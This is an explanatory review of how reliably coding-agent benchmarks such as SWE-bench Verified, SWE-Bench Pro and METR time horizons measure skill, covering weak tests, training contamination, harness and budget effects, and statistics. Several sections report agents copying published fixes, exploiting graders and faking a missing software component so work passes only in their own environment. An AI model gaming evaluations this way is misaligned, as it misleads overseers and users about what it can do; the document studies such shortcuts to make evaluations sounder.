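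Programmers use *mutation testing* to find out where tests are missing. They put a small error into a working program, for example by changing "at least 18" to "more than 18", and run the tests. If every test passes, the tests cannot detect that error. Estevam used this method for a benchmark in which agents turn the rules of a medical questionnaire into code. The hidden tests caught all 1,955 faulty versions. Estevam concludes only that the tests cover the listed types of error, because the errors and the tests targeted the same boundaries.

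On SWE-bench Verified, the tests miss more errors when the errors are subtle. In 131 tasks, Zhang, Bai and colleagues deleted one of the lines that the reference solution added, and the tests caught almost all of these crude errors. *Probe to Generate* (2026) reports an experiment on all 500 tasks, in which errors inserted by fixed rules went undetected in 10% of the tasks and errors written by a language model went undetected in 76%. The 76% figure is more worrying because an agent's mistakes probably look more like plausible code than like a missing line.

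However, an altered program that passes the tests can still be correct. When Zhang, Bai and colleagues cut or corrupted reference solutions for Terminal-Bench 4.0, 44 of the 133 altered versions passed the official tests. Manual review found that 34 of those 44 still met every requirement. Some had lost only a printed message. The 76% may therefore overstate how many tasks have weak tests, and someone has to examine the programs that passed before concluding that the tests are weak.

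In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) generated tests for code that the existing SWE-bench Verified tests did not reach, then added tests to catch plausible but incorrect patches. They ran the new tests on patches by the benchmark's 30 leading agents, and the tests rejected 19.78% of the patches that had previously passed. The top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

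Tests written to reduce wrong acceptances can easily add wrong rejections, so the new tests had to be checked too. Before reporting their main results, Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 with new tests that were tied to the particular behaviour of the reference solution, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026). They revised or removed those tests. The corrected scores still depend on their judgement of which behaviour each task requires, so 62.20% can't simply replace 78.80% as the true score.

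To check whether tests are too strict, an auditor can write a different, valid solution and see whether it passes. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports such an audit of SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training agents. Two AI models from different companies looked for test conditions that might reject a correct patch. A suspected error was counted only if the tests rejected an actual alternative fix. The rejections are therefore confirmed, but only a language model judged whether the alternative fixes were reasonable.

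Such tasks are harder to repair than to find. The SWE-Gym audit included 588 attempts to add the missing requirement to the instructions without giving away the solution, and only 184 passed the checks that followed. Detailed instructions can make a strict test fair, but they also leave the agent less to work out. FrontierCode instead uses tests that adapt to the agent's solution.

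## Does a high score show skill, or prior exposure and shortcuts?

An agent can pass a task without the skill that the task is supposed to require. This can happen in three ways, and each leaves different evidence:

- *The model learned the solution in training.* Evaluators use the word *contamination* for exposure to test tasks or their solutions before the test. They look for it by asking the model about a task without showing it the code, or by comparing its scores on familiar and unfamiliar tasks.
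- *The agent found the solution during the test.* The transcript, a record of everything the agent did, shows where it looked. A second run with the answer out of reach shows how much the answer helped.
- *The agent satisfied the grader without doing the task.* Reviewers can discover this by reading patches that passed, or by grading them again in a clean copy of the environment.

### Testing what a model remembers

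OpenAI began to suspect contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, django-14725, the hidden tests use a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the instructions don't explicitly require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned an `edit_only` parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", referring to Django versions. The parameter was in fact added in 4.1, and OpenAI concluded that the model had information from Django's release notes, which it would have seen in training.

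OpenAI then built an automatic probe for all the tasks in the benchmark:

1. GPT-5 received a task's identifying number, description, reference solution and hidden tests.
2. Over 15 turns, it questioned another model about the task and adapted its approach to the earlier answers. The models it questioned were the chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.
3. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new task-specific information the answer contained, and labelled the contamination on a scale from "none" to "strong".
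4. For each "strong" result, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away in its questions.
5. OpenAI's researchers read the strong examples that the company published.

All three models reproduced details of some tasks or fixes. Gemini gave the clearest example when it recalled the username fix from the task's number alone. GPT-5.2 received a task number and part of an issue's title, which said that Django's login code shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It produced the two lines that Django had added, including a check for a missing password, which the hint didn't mention. OpenAI calls this the exact reference solution, but GPT-5.2 put the lines too early in the function, before the code that looks for the username under another name.

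Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and function in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, and quoted a comment and four lines of code that the fix had removed. An agent receives those lines with the task, as part of the old version of the project, so the example shows familiarity with Astropy's code more than memory of a solution.

OpenAI did not publish how many tasks were contaminated. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang et al., 2026) estimates this using a similar probe with human judges. The judges revealed each issue gradually, without any code, and looked for details in the model's answers that weren't in the prompt. For every model tested, they found clear signs of exposure on more than 65% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. Models recalled parts of the actual patch or tests on more than 18%. The 65% includes cases where a model only named the right file or function, which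 it might have inferred from general knowledge of the project.

In the same probe, OpenAI found fewer and milder cases on SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix. This was one reason OpenAI recommended that benchmark, though it later withdrew the recommendation because of faulty tasks.

### How much does exposure raise a score?

A model that remembers a two-line fix might also be able to work it out, so proof of exposure is not proof of a higher score. Jarmak proposes measuring the difference directly, for each model separately:

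inflation gap = score on public tasks − score on matched unseen tasks

The unseen tasks have to be as hard as the public ones, which is difficult to arrange. Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, tested two Claude models. According to Jarmak, the models did about three times as well on Verified as on the comparison tasks, and about six times as well at finding the files to change. Jarmak considers these figures only a rough indication, because the study did not establish that the two sets were equally difficult.

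In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models only a project's name and an issue's text, and asked which file needed changing. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. On tasks from seven other popular Python projects, the best models did so for only a little over half. All ten models also did worse on newer issues from the twelve projects used in SWE-bench, which suggests that they had memorised particular tasks as well as the layout of the projects.

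In another experiment, Liang and colleagues gave eight models the code just before each change in the accepted fix. Depending on the model, the continuation matched at least one passage of the fix word for word in 11.7% to 31.6% of tasks. Both experiments are good evidence of exposure, but they don't measure its effect on scores. An agent in a normal test can search the repository for the right file instead of remembering it.

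Chen and colleagues avoided the matching problem by giving agents altered versions of the same tasks. They reworded the issue, renamed the project's files and functions, reordered the code within files, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did. They ran the tests on the reordered and rewritten versions to confirm that the original bug remained and everything else still worked.

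| Model | Original tasks | Disguised tasks | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

Gemini attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of exposure, so its larger drop isn't comparable with the others. For the other three models, renaming alone lowered their scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue made little or no difference.

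Scores may drop on disguised code only because it is harder to understand. In one example from Chen and colleagues, "QuerySet" becomes "LedgerSuite", which is a worse description of a set of database queries. To test this explanation, they disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This suggests that the disguise doesn't make tasks harder in itself, but the sample is small. On SWE-bench Verified, the model solved about a quarter fewer tasks when they were disguised. The same drop here would be only four or five tasks, which chance could hide.

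These are still the best estimates of the effect on coding agents, and they are much smaller than one might expect from the 65% exposure rate. They also don't separate memory of particular fixes from familiarity with the project. In one Django task, the agent took 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the disguised ones, and submitted the same patch both times. That familiarity would benefit a company that uses Django, but the score with disguised names is probably the better guide for a company with private code.

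### Shortcuts during the test

SWE-bench tasks come from bugs that somebody has already fixed, so an agent may be able to find the answer. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Cursor used a language model to review 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 working on SWE-Bench Pro, and it classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. Most of the fixes came from the public web, and some from project history left in the test environment.

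Cursor then blocked both sources and reran the test. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Cursor competes with the other companies whose models it tested, but its own model's score fell the most.

An agent may copy an answer to a task it could have solved itself. If 63% of Opus 4.8's successes were copied, they account for about 55 points of its 87.1% score, yet the score dropped by only 14 points. The model apparently solved roughly three quarters of those tasks without copying. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports a similar result for another frontier model, which had copied the reference solution on 351 tasks that it passed. With access to the source blocked, it still passed 237 of them (68%).

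Sometimes a task's instructions contain the answer. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Aleithan and colleagues that corrected SWE-bench results for leaked solutions and weak tests. One agent's success rate fell from about 12.5% to about 4%, but the correction doesn't show how much of the drop came from each problem.

A score that depends on finding a published fix is poor evidence of how well an agent would fix a new bug in a company's own code, where no published fix exists. Programmers can look for existing fixes at work, though, and Jain accepts that some evaluations should allow this.

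Other shortcuts exploit the grader. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) cites a system called BenchJack that got near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks without solving the intended tasks. Another team found that 16% of 1,968 tasks were open to such exploits. These experiments show that the graders have weaknesses, but not how often ordinary agents exploit them. Agents sometimes do so unprompted. In a few runs for *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, agents that couldn't download a software component faked one. Their work passed in the environment where they had made it but failed in a clean copy.

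### How evaluators look for shortcuts

An odd pattern of scores can be the first clue that a model is using shortcuts. At the AI company Poolside, a model in training gained 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend without a similar jump on other benchmarks. Adams, Patankar and Martin, in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, trace the gain to project history left in the test environment.

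Finding individual cases requires reading transcripts, and language models now do much of this reading. Luo and colleagues at Scale AI, which created SWE-Bench Pro, examined 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. An automatic scan marked suspicious actions, one model judged whether the agent had earned its pass, and a second model challenged that judgement. If the two disagreed, a third model decided. The judges recorded a violation only if the transcript showed a specific shortcut, a knowing choice by the agent to take it, and a link between the shortcut and the grade.

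On SWE-Bench Pro, the share of compared tasks with a violation rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, it fell from 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol to zero for GPT-6 Astra. These rates depend on the benchmark as well as the model, since GPT-5.6 Sol's was only 13% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Luo and colleagues also did not give every model the same access to the internet and project history.

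The researchers checked the judges against 39 runs that two of them had labelled by hand. Those two agreed on 31 runs, and the judges gave the same verdict on all 31. The other eight were presumably the difficult cases, so the check provides little evidence of how well the judges handle those.

The team behind GSO, a benchmark in which agents try to make programs faster, also reviews patches that pass its tests. *Hungry Hungry Reward Hackers and How We Catch Them* explains that a language model compares the agent's patch with an expert's, using a rubric that separates real improvements from tricks. The model does this several times, and the team uses the majority verdict.

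METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, describes six runs per task in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs. Several human reviewers then check the flagged runs and decide any changes to the scores.

Even after careful review, evaluators must decide how to score a flagged run. Counting it as a success or a failure requires an assumption about whether the agent could have done the task honestly. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is the human working time of tasks that an agent is predicted to complete half the time. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more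 than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the runs in which it detected cheating.

### Defences and their costs

Evaluators can prevent agents from looking up most fixes by isolating the test environment. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* lets the agent contact only the model that runs it, and grades each patch in a fresh copy of the project. This isolation also removes online documentation that agents would use at work. Under these conditions, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the benchmark's 642 tasks. Looking up the fixes can't explain that score, but the model could have memorized them during training, because they were public before it existed.

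*Private tasks* protect against both memory and retrieval. Jarmak considers the strongest control on exposure to be a private set built the same way as the public one. Such a set is expensive to build, and its protection weakens as more people receive the tasks or developers repeatedly use them to tune an agent. Running the test can also expose the tasks, because they pass through the computers of whoever hosts the model. For this reason, METR runs open models only on hosts that retain no data.

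Outsiders also cannot check the tasks in a private benchmark. Ganhotra gives the example of OpenAI's "Expert-SWE (Internal)". OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on it, but did not disclose what the benchmark contained or how it was vetted. Auditors found serious faults in carefully screened public benchmarks, and there is no reason to expect fewer in private ones.

*Tasks dated after training* can stay public. A task counts for a model only if its material first became public after the model's training data ended. Evaluators have to apply this rule to each model separately, and they depend on developers to state the cut-off date accurately. The tasks also need a closed environment, because the fix may be online by the time of the test.

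The main drawback of new tasks is that scores become hard to compare. GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 17.27% of the newer tasks used by Chen and colleagues. Much of this gap of nearly 30 points probably comes from harder tasks rather than contamination, because disguising the Verified tasks lowered the score by only 11 points. Contamination may explain more of the gap if the model could still use much of what it had memorized to solve the disguised tasks.

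*Canary strings* are unusual pieces of text that benchmark authors put in their files so that AI developers can find and exclude those files from training data. They take almost no effort to add, but they work only if developers filter for them and every copy keeps the marker. They also don't keep the original project out of training data. GPT-5.2's knowledge of `edit_only` was about Django itself, so a marker in the benchmark's files would not have removed it. OpenAI also recommends putting benchmarks behind a password, but that doesn't keep the original project out either.

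*Altered tasks* let evaluators keep using material that models may have seen. Estevam wrote tasks based on the PHQ-9, a well-known depression questionnaire, and changed its scoring thresholds. A model that relied on memory would apply the old thresholds. None of the 81 errors that could be compared followed the original rules. The experiment tested only two versions of Google's Gemma 4, so other models may behave differently. Estevam's program can also generate a new set of tasks whenever the old one leaks, but someone has to check each new set, because the tests in one regenerated set missed an error of a kind the original tests had caught.

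Evaluators can report *a separate score for clean tasks* when they know which tasks a model has probably seen. Ganhotra notes that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, its screens for memorisation flagged some tasks in three versions of SWE-bench. A second score that excludes such tasks would be easy to calculate and would keep the rest of the benchmark in use, but it would be less precise because it would rest on fewer tasks. The flagged tasks may also be easier than the others, so a lower score on the rest would not by itself prove that memorisation had raised the original score.

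## How much of a score is due to the tool setup, the budget and chance?

Even with sound tasks and no leaked answers, the same model may score higher in another harness, with more memory, or on a second try. Gorinova and colleagues argue that changing any one part of the setup around a model can shift its score about as much as a new model generation does. They work for Tessl, a tool vendor that benefits if buyers believe this, so their figures are worth tracing to their sources.

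The paper's main evidence is a list of nine Terminal-Bench leaderboard entries for Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 58.0% in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code, and 79.8% in another harness, ForgeCode. This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because each harness comes from a different organisation, some of which may have tuned theirs to the benchmark, and the list omits effort settings and machines. Another range in the paper, 4 to 10 points for Claude Opus 4.5, comes from a web page by the company Morph Labs. The paper's source on machine resources is stronger, because Anthropic changed one thing at a time.

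### Changing only the harness

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified without internet access, using three harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent. They also repeated runs with nothing changed, to check whether scores differed more between harnesses than between identical runs.

On the 45 hardest tasks, switching the harness changed the verdict on a median of 13% of tasks, the same as repeating the run unchanged. Switching the model changed 26%. Four of the models also attempted a larger set of 445 tasks, where the 90% interval ruled out a difference of more than five points in eight of the twelve comparisons between harnesses.

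Each exception was specific to one model and one harness. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two, probably because it does not prompt the model to continue when a response reaches the length limit. Of the 34 attempts that ended this way, 33 failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks, but the two were less than two points apart on the larger set.

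*SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports a similar experiment with three models on 642 tasks:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The first two models scored so close to 100% that a better harness could add little. Inkling, the weakest, scored 7.5 points higher with its best harness than with its worst. On 65 tasks about making software faster, *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) found no significant difference between harnesses, while the choice of model changed the average by up to 12.7 points. With 65 tasks, the study could easily have missed a harness effect of a few points.

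Harness design matters more when resources are short. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited a model to reading 20,480 tokens (the word fragments that models process) at once. The model solved 43 of 169 tasks when given the full conversation in its original order. It solved 72, a gain of 17 percentage points, when the harness shortened old tool results and intervened whenever the agent stalled or repeated itself.

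A poor connection between harness and benchmark can have an even larger effect. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. With mature harnesses and ample budgets, differences between harnesses seem to rarely exceed five points, so the 22-point gap on the leaderboard is not typical.

### Effort, limits and machines

The effect of a budget can depend on the harness too. Liu and Han turned off Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's reasoning, the text it writes before it answers. The model's score on the 45 hard tasks fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2.2 points in Claude Code and 3.4 in OpenCode. One task accounts for 2.2 points, so the two rises may be noise.

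They also raised the response limit that had held back OpenCode. On 73 tasks where the limit had cut off at least one attempt, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, about nine percentage points. Chance could still explain this, and the gain over the whole benchmark would be much smaller because most tasks never reached the limit.

Machine resources can also affect a score, but they are rarely reported with it. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* kept the Claude model and harness fixed and varied only these resources. The score was six points higher with no limit than with the recommended amounts strictly enforced.

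Up to three times the recommended amount, fewer tasks crashed (2.1% instead of 5.8%), but the score hardly changed because most crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the score rose because agents could use methods that had previously run out of memory. In one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of Python libraries, which fails on a small machine before they have written any code. Other models write the mathematics themselves and need much less memory.

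On SWE-bench, where tasks need fewer resources, giving agents five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to distrust leads below three points unless the evaluators document and match their setups.

### One harness for every model, or the best for each?

The benchmark FrontierSWE runs all models at maximum effort in its own minimal harness, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*. FrontierCode uses different harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, for different models, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

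Testing every model in the same harness shows which one does more with the same tools, which is useful to a company that builds its own harness. Testing each model in its best harness shows what the strongest available product can do. Buyers of finished products and people assessing dangerous capabilities need this second comparison.

Using the same harness for every model still favors some models over others. An evaluator who had chosen OpenCode would have underrated Qwen3.8-27B by 8 to 9 points. Running every model in two or three harnesses would reveal these differences, but it multiplies the cost.

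The best-harness approach makes differences in scores hard to explain. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) finds that developers' own scores for Claude and Gemini models are 2 to 4 points higher than the best open-source results for the same models. The survey attributes the gap to harness decisions, which it takes to include extra computation and choosing among several candidate patches. But the scores come from separate evaluations, which may also differ in other ways. For example, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for its o3 model because of technical problems, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*.

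### Timing the reference solutions again

Some benchmarks ask agents to make a program faster and compare the result with an expert's patch. The computer used for the test affects the measured speed of both. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) reran 740 reference solutions from three such benchmarks three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine, and checked whether each solution still met the benchmark's rule for including the task.

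| Benchmark | Tasks | Faster than the old code in all 12 reruns | Met the benchmark's rule in all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 |

SWE-Perf's reference solutions changed running time by a median of only 0.03%, while repeated timings of the same task typically varied by 1.4 percentage points. That variation was no larger than in the other benchmarks, but the changes were too small to stand out from it. An agent's failure to match such a solution may therefore be due to random variation.

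The scoring rule is another source of disagreement. GSO counts the tasks on which an agent's patch is at least as fast as the reference solution. SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speed-up by the reference speed-up and combines these ratios with a harmonic mean, which gives very low ratios great weight. An agent that matched the reference on 497 of 498 tasks and got the minimum ratio of 0.001 on the other would score 498 / (497 + 1,000), or 0.33, instead of 1.

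For the eight agents that Chen, Sun and colleagues examined, the ten worst tasks accounted for 58.5% to 82.8% of the weight in the SWE-fficiency score. The agent based on GPT-5 came second of the eight on SWE-fficiency and seventh on GSO. The two benchmarks also contain different tasks, so the scoring rule explains only part of the difference in rank.

### How much is chance?

Models usually choose their words partly at random, and a small difference early in a run can change the rest of it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of one model on a Django task that were identical for the first 93 tokens. One run then continued with "Let me search", looked in a single file and put its patch in the wrong place. The other continued with "Let me check", searched the whole directory and solved the task. The runs differed even with the randomness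 setting at zero, because rounding and the way servers group requests still cause small differences.

One study ran three models in two harnesses at two randomness settings, repeating each combination ten times on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, depending on the combination.

Chance also enters through the choice of tasks. If an agent passes a share *p* of *n* unrelated tasks, the standard error of its score is:

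standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

About 95% of the time, a score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the rate the agent would achieve on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 points, so the margin is about 3.5 points either way. Averaging several runs reduces the error from random variation between runs, but not the error from having only 500 tasks.

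In October 2026, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reported 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra. With 132 tasks, the formula gives a margin of at most 8.5 points on the higher score. The actual margin may be smaller because FrontierCode gives partial marks, which vary less than passes and failures with the same average. Even so, the two averages alone are not enough to rule out chance as the cause of the 2.7-point lead.

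The formula assumes that the outcomes of different tasks are independent. Tasks from the same project break this assumption, since an agent that understands Django's structure will tend to do well on many Django tasks. If tasks come in groups of *m* and outcomes within a group have a correlation of *r*, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)r). If 500 tasks come from ten projects with 50 tasks each, and *r* is only 0.05, the factor is 1.86 and the margin widens from 3.5 to 6.5 points. The wider margin matters more for a claim about Python projects in general than for a claim about those ten.

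### Comparing two agents task by task

When two agents attempt the same tasks, much of the sampling error cancels out, because a hard set of tasks lowers both scores. The evidence about which agent is better lies in the tasks that only one of them solved. Suppose one agent solves 400 of 500 tasks and another solves 390:

- If the first agent alone solves 30 tasks and the second alone solves 20, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five.
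- If the first alone solves 11 and the second alone solves 1, chance would do so about six times in a thousand.

Both leads are two points, but only the second is good evidence of a difference. Anyone can make this comparison for SWE-bench Verified because Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* publishes 134 systems' results on every task.

Pairing results by task doesn't make up for having very few tasks. Two runs on Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks had different outcomes on about six of them. Even if one run had solved all six and the other none, the difference would be barely statistically significant. With 445 tasks, Liu and Han could detect a difference of about five percentage points four times in five.

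Using a larger set of tasks doesn't remove the luck in a single run either. When Liu and Han first ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, its scores in the three harnesses differed by at most 0.2 points. When they repeated the run, it scored 3.4 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, a significant difference by the usual test. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a real improvement of two points on SWE-bench Verified typically takes nine runs of each agent, and detecting an improvement of one point takes 36.

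Publishing only a model's highest score across effort levels tends to overstate its ability, because the highest score is partly due to luck. Suppose effort makes no difference to a model and each level's average score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best of five levels will be about 1.7 points above the true score on average, and the best of two about 0.8. A model with a single level gets no such advantage. FrontierCode's results are open to this bias. LLM Reference's *FrontierCode Main* shows that Claude Opus 5.5's published score on version 1.1 came from medium effort. More effort may have made its patches worse, or medium may have scored highest by chance. Evaluators can avoid the bias by fixing the level in advance, choosing it on separate tasks or publishing every level's score.

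### Success over several attempts

Repeated runs also show whether an agent can solve a task at least once or every time. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts at a task, evaluators can imagine drawing *k* of those attempts at random. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Then:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

chance that all k succeed = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The fraction in the first formula is the share of draws that contain only failures, and the second formula gives the share that contain only successes. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 92%. The chance that three of those attempts, drawn at random, all succeed is 1/120, or under 1%. A benchmark averages these values over its tasks.

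One of the models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once (its pass@5) and 15.5% every time. If every task had been equally hard for it, those last two figures would have been about 88% and 0.5%, so the model was fairly predictable on many individual tasks. In real work, though, developers don't have hidden tests to identify the right patch among the five.

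An agent's average score can be stable across runs even when its results on individual tasks vary. *AgentLens* (2026) reports that one model's overall quality score had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100 across five runs. Yet on 16 of the 32 test scenarios, the agent passed in some runs and failed in others.

Consistent results can also be wrong. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) had four models attempt 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks five times each. GPT-5 submitted a patch every time, but on 19 tasks all five patches failed. The failed patches for the same task were much more alike than patches for unrelated tasks, and Mehta concludes that the model kept misreading the issue in the same way. This comparison exaggerates the similarity, since any two patches for one task tend to involve the same files and names. Some of the failed patches may also have been correct, since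 OpenAI found faulty tests in this benchmark. Even so, a team can't treat agreement between five runs as proof that a patch is correct.

### Cost per solved task

Two agents with the same score can cost very different amounts. The usual measure is the cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of tasks solved. Liu and Han found that GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts at the hard tasks with Claude Code and 36 with OpenCode, a difference that could be due to chance. The cost per solved task was 4.28 yuan with Claude Code and 1.36 yuan with OpenCode.

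One reason is that Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with 7,000 for OpenCode and 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three. It took 141 steps, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and each step sends the growing conversation again.

Token counts can be a misleading measure of cost. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared three harnesses on 50 tasks. Each model's pass rate differed by at most eight points between harnesses, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Vats and Golev infer that OpenCode costs about 40 times as much. However, providers charge less for text that the model has just processed. In Liu and Han's study, one company charged 29% of the normal price for such text and another charged 3%.

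Part of the gap in token counts may come from how the harnesses count. Goose's figure with one model works out to under 800 tokens per turn, which seems too low to include the conversation that a harness resends each turn.

Cost per solved task also leaves out the cost of reviewing patches. Suppose one agent costs $1 per attempt and solves half its tasks, while another costs $3 and solves three quarters. They cost $2 and $4 per solved task, so the first looks cheaper. If an engineer spends $20 worth of time reviewing the patch from each attempt, the figures become $42 and about $31, and the second agent is cheaper.

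## Can capability be expressed as hours of human work?

A percentage score depends on how hard the benchmark's tasks are. Claude Fable 5's 44.5% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is probably a greater achievement than 80% on SWE-bench Verified, and neither number is easy to relate to a day's work. METR instead measures capability in hours. Its *time horizon* is how long humans take to do tasks that an agent has a predicted 50% chance of completing.

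### From timed people to a number

METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and security to attempt its tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which limits the influence of one very slow person. If two people finish in two hours and eight hours, the geometric mean is the square root of 2 × 8, or four hours, while the ordinary average is five.

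An agent then attempts each task several times, and an automatic check passes or fails each attempt. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success to human time:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(ln h − ln t)))

Here *p* is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. The 50% time horizon is *h*, because when *t* equals *h* the exponent is zero and *p* is one half. The slope *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula uses the logarithm of *t*, so doubling a task's length from one hour to two changes the odds of success by the same factor as doubling it from ten hours to twenty.

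METR's software finds the *h* and *b* that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, and the software weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

Rearranging the formula gives the task length for any other success rate. For 80%, it is:

80% horizon = h(1/4)^(1/b)

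Suppose an agent has *h* = 12 hours and *b* = 0.6, which is close to METR's March 2026 result for Claude Opus 4.6. For a two-hour task, ln 12 − ln 2 is 1.79, and multiplying by 0.6 gives 1.08, so the predicted success rate is about 75%. The 80% horizon is 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 1.2 hours. An agent with the same 50% horizon and a steeper curve would be much more dependable on short tasks:

| Human time | Success with b = 0.6 | Success with b = 1.2 |
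|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% | 99% |
| 2 hours | 75% | 90% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% | 19% |
| *80% horizon* | *1.2 hours* | *3.8 hours* |

Someone who can't check every result might want a 99% horizon. With *b* = 0.6, the formula gives about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

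### What a horizon does not mean

The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon are hours of human work, not the time the agent takes. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write the code in one go and have less to look up.

A 12-hour horizon also does not mean that the agent has an even chance on every 12-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task, the model either passed every time or failed every time. That figure would have been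 about 60% if human time alone determined the chance of success. A manager can therefore predict the result much better from seeing the agent try a similar task than from knowing only how long the task would take a person.

A horizon of eight hours doesn't mean an agent can do a person's job for a day. Most jobs include work with other people and results that no program can score. METR's tasks are also single pieces of work that can't easily be split up. A thousand separate one-hour problems count as one-hour tasks, however long all of them would take together.

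### Whose hours?

The current version of the suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks. They come from three sets:

- 66 short software tasks, called SWAA;
- 157 tasks in software, machine learning and security, called HCAST;
- five machine-learning research tasks, called RE-Bench.

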